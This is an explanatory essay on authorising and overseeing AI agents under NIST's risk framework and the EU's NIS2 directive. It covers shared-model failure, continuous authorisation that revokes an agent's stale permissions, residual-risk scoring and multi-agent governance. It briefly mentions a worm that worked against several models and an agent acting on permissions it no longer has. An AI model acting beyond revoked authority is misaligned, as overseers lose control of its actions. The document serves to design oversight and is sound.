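Each of the fifty risk records gives the same figure, 1%, whether the tools fail independently or share a model. Sharing a model makes years with any failure much rarer and leaves the average number of failures unchanged, but it does harm because all the tools fail together. If the agency has enough staff to repair three tools at once, independent failures will exceed that number about once in 630 years, with four or five tools down, while the shared model will exceed it once in 100 years, with all fifty down.

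Real systems usually fall between these extremes. If half of each tool's risk comes from the shared model and half from its own faults, the chance that at least one tool fails is 23% and the chance that all fifty fail is 0.5%.

The federal scheme includes a role that NIST calls the risk executive, which may be one person, an office or a board. Its duties include considering aggregated risk. NIST also suggests investigating the root causes of risks that several parts of an organisation share. The risk executive cannot do either with fifty records that each give only a probability of 1%. The records would also have to name the model, data sources, credentials and suppliers that each system depends on.

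NIST excludes combining different types of risk, such as financial and safety risk, from the document's scope, though one faulty model could cause both kinds of loss. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) covers the wider task of managing cybersecurity alongside an organisation's other risks. Its approach combines the risk registers of the organisation's parts, so it too depends on whether those registers show what the systems share.

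Under the federal scheme, NIST allows type authorisation, in which one set of documents covers identical copies of a system at many sites. This saves a great deal of repeated work, but it can hide the risk of the copies failing together. To qualify, they must have the same software and configuration, which also makes them likely to fail together. An official at each site accepts the risk of using the system there, but that decision doesn't address whether the agency can cope if every site loses it.

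Once the agency knows about the shared model, it can set a limit for the whole group. If it will tolerate only a 0.1% yearly chance of losing all fifty tools, the model's chance of failure must be a tenth of what any single owner accepted. The agency could also split the tools between two models. If the models fail independently, the chance of losing all fifty tools falls to 0.01%, while the chance of losing at least twenty-five rises to about 2%. Different models can have the same weakness, though. *AgentWorm* reports a worm that worked against all five models tested.

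### Accepting limits in advance

Two proposals from 2026 would let an official approve limits on an agent instead of approving one version of it. The first, *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), derives an "operating envelope" from the agent's purpose, the organisation's legal duties and the ways the plan could fail. The envelope lists what the agent may do and when it must ask a person. A named person then decides whether to accept the residual risk.

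Their method also records whether each necessary safeguard is sufficient, partly sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. The last category is useful because a company may own a testing tool without having shown that it can test this agent. Evidence from an earlier approval counts only while its conditions still hold, so a change of model could move a safeguard from "sufficient" back to "not yet demonstrated". Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank and have not yet tested whether it improves real decisions.

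The second proposal has software adjust an agent's authority as conditions change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to the present situation. Suppose tests in calm markets showed that a trading agent could safely place orders of up to $1 million. If prices then swing violently, the tests are still valid but no longer apply. The software might cut the limit to $100,000 or require human approval, even though the agent has not changed. If calm returns, the limit can rise again, but never above a ceiling that a person has set.

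Orders already in a queue need a separate check. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the limit and the version number becomes 42. The program that sends orders then rejects this one because it carries the old number. Without that check, the agent could go on acting on permissions it no longer has.

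Similarly, an agent that learns a new skill or rewrites its own instructions does not automatically keep its old authority. This addresses the problem of the dated authorisation well, and it can respect the ban on delegation, because a person accepts the ceiling and the rules for lowering it. But those rules must anticipate which changes matter, and the software can react only to changes it detects. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading and does not claim that it prevents harm in other fields. Khan and Syed's proposal for chains of agents has similar limits.

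### Measuring risk along a path

An official also needs to know how much risk the safeguards leave. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, calculate it for one path at a time, from the first fault to the final harm:

Risk = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

F is how often the threat arises, Rᵢ how easily it can reach the system, E how easy the weakness is to exploit, S the severity of the final harm, and A how much the failure widens before causing that harm. K, which measures the safeguards, is the chance of catastrophe within a set time without them, divided by the chance with them.

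One simulated case is a warehouse robot. Corrupted sensor readings mislead its planning software, the plan arrives late, and the robot misses its deadline for stopping. In the simulation, the safeguards have a K of 1.53 and leave a 51% chance of catastrophe within three-quarters of a second of the fault. Without them, the chance would be about 77%. An official who knew only that the robot had safeguards might have assumed they reduced the risk much more.

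The method does not count safeguards that lie off the path, and it can also prevent double counting. Two filters that each miss one attack in a hundred have a combined K of 10,000 if their misses are independent, but only 100 if both run the same model. Karim and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the effects of overlapping safeguards.

The final scores are harder to use. Karim and colleagues intend them only for comparison, and the robot's score of 2,563,283 is not an amount of money or a number of injuries, so an agency could not check it against a tolerance such as one serious accident in ten years. And if analysts scored each of the fifty tools separately, they would get the same fifty scores whether or not the tools shared a model. To account for a shared model, they would have to draw another path from the model's failure to the loss of all fifty tools.

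### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Fifty tools in one agency are at least under the same leadership. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when agents from different organisations interact. Researchers at Australia's Gradient Institute wrote the framework for the Australian government. It distinguishes three settings by the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

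| Setting | Example | Who sets the rules | Who can apply safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's agents process its own claims | One organisation | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade in one marketplace | The participants together, or a mediator | Each company and the shared body |
| Open environment | An agent deals with strangers' agents on the internet | No central authority | Each company, and others only through collective action |

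In the first setting, an authorising official could accept the risk much as in a federal agency. For the second, the rough equivalent in NIST's scheme is joint authorisation, where officials from several organisations accept a risk together. The authorisation lapses if they stop agreeing. In an open environment, a company can decide how much risk to take when its own agent deals with strangers, but nobody has the authority to accept the combined risk of all the agents there.

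Reid and colleagues identify four practices that become harder as agents interact: tracing who caused an outcome, making sure that each agent acts on somebody's authority, supervising agents, and testing whether they are fit for use. Some of the difficulty comes from replacing people with agents. The threat of dismissal can deter an employee from being careless, but it does not deter an agent. Agents copied from one specification can also all make the same mistake at once, whereas employees make different mistakes.

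The framework is more useful for identifying who could act than for deciding what they should do. It offers possible safeguards for each risk without prescribing any, and it makes no policy recommendations. Much of it also concerns the future. When the researchers consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents across their own departments, let alone with other companies. Consumers may make such connections first, since they can start an agent without asking a risk department, and some of their agents already use companies' online services.

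### What boards must do

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 places the duty higher in the organisation than the US scheme does. It covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. Their boards must approve and oversee cybersecurity measures and take training, and board members can be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

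A board is better placed than a system owner to notice that fifty departments rely on one model, and it can make them change. But it approves measures for the whole organisation and may never see the risk record of a particular agent. A federal authorising official sees that record but may know little about the other 49 departments. Named officials could accept individual risks while the board sets a limit for everything that depends on the same supplier.

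Even a careful board assesses only its own company's risk. If fifty banks use the same model, the calculation for fifty tools applies to the banking system, even though each board can correctly report a 1% risk. NIS2 gives governments some ways to find such dependencies. Companies must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, so an authority can notice when one supplier's fault appears in many reports. EU governments and the Commission can also jointly assess the risks of critical supply chains before anything fails.

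### Risks that fall on outsiders

The federal scheme directs officials to weigh possible harm to individuals, other organisations and the nation. NIST also asks organisations to identify others on whom they could impose risks. But considering the risk to others doesn't mean they have consented to it. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents.

A federal official has some claim to accept risks for the public, because the official's agency answers to an elected government. That claim is weaker when the agency that benefits from a system also judges its risks. NIST requires independent assessors for systems whose failure could do moderate or serious harm, but the person who accepts the risk still works for the agency. A company has an even weaker claim, because it can ask its customers to agree to a risk in a contract, but most of the people its AI agent could harm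 may never have dealt with the company.

A company can have a strong incentive to accept a risk that is bad for society as a whole. Suppose an agent earns a company €2 million a year and has a 1% yearly chance of a failure that would cost the company €10 million and everyone else €500 million. The company's own expected loss is €0.1 million a year, so running the agent is clearly worthwhile for the company. Including losses to everyone else, the expected loss is €5.1 million a year, more than twice the benefit.

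A €10 million fine after every failure would raise the company's expected loss only to €0.2 million. And because NIS2 fines companies for breaking its rules, a company that followed them and still had a failure might pay no fine. Making the company compensate everyone would change its decision if it could pay. But if it had only €100 million, its expected loss could not exceed €1 million, and running the agent would still be profitable. Insurance would help the victims recover their money, but as NIST points out, transferring a risk doesn't make the harm less likely or less severe.

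For risks of this size, a government has to set limits beforehand, for example by requiring enough insurance to cover harm to outsiders or by forbidding certain uses. Only a government has recognised authority to accept a risk on behalf of everyone in a country, but that authority does not extend to people abroad, whom an agent on the internet can reach just as easily.

### The case for faster approval

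Every extra check delays systems that might be safer than those they replace. Suppose an old system has a 5% yearly chance of a serious failure and its replacement has 1%. Six months of review adds about two percentage points of risk, because the old system stays in use. If the review finds faults that bring the replacement's risk down to 0.5%, the new system has to run for four years to make up for the delay. An adaptive system may have changed a lot by then. NIST also notes that organisations with little tolerance for risk may fail to develop abilities they need.

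Approval can also be quicker when the agent has less authority. An agent that only reads public documents needs less examination than one that pays invoices. Cuneo and colleagues point out that the less independent version is sometimes the better choice, if it brings the same benefit at a lower cost. NIST similarly suggests starting ongoing authorisation with systems whose failure would do little harm.

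Easy approval encourages people to build more systems, which raises the overall risk. If each tool independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, doubling the number of tools from fifty to a hundred raises the yearly chance of at least one failure from 39% to 63%. Faster approval therefore needs a limit on total risk as well as on each tool's risk.

An agency can save time without weakening the most important check by concentrating its reviews on whatever its systems share. Full reviews of fifty tools that use the same model, at 20 working days each, take 1,000 days and repeat the work of examining that model fifty times. Reviewing the model once for 60 days, then spending two days on each tool's permissions and data, takes 160 days. The agency would have to repeat the 60-day review when the model changed, but even five repeats would bring the total to 460 days, less than half the time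 needed for fifty full reviews.
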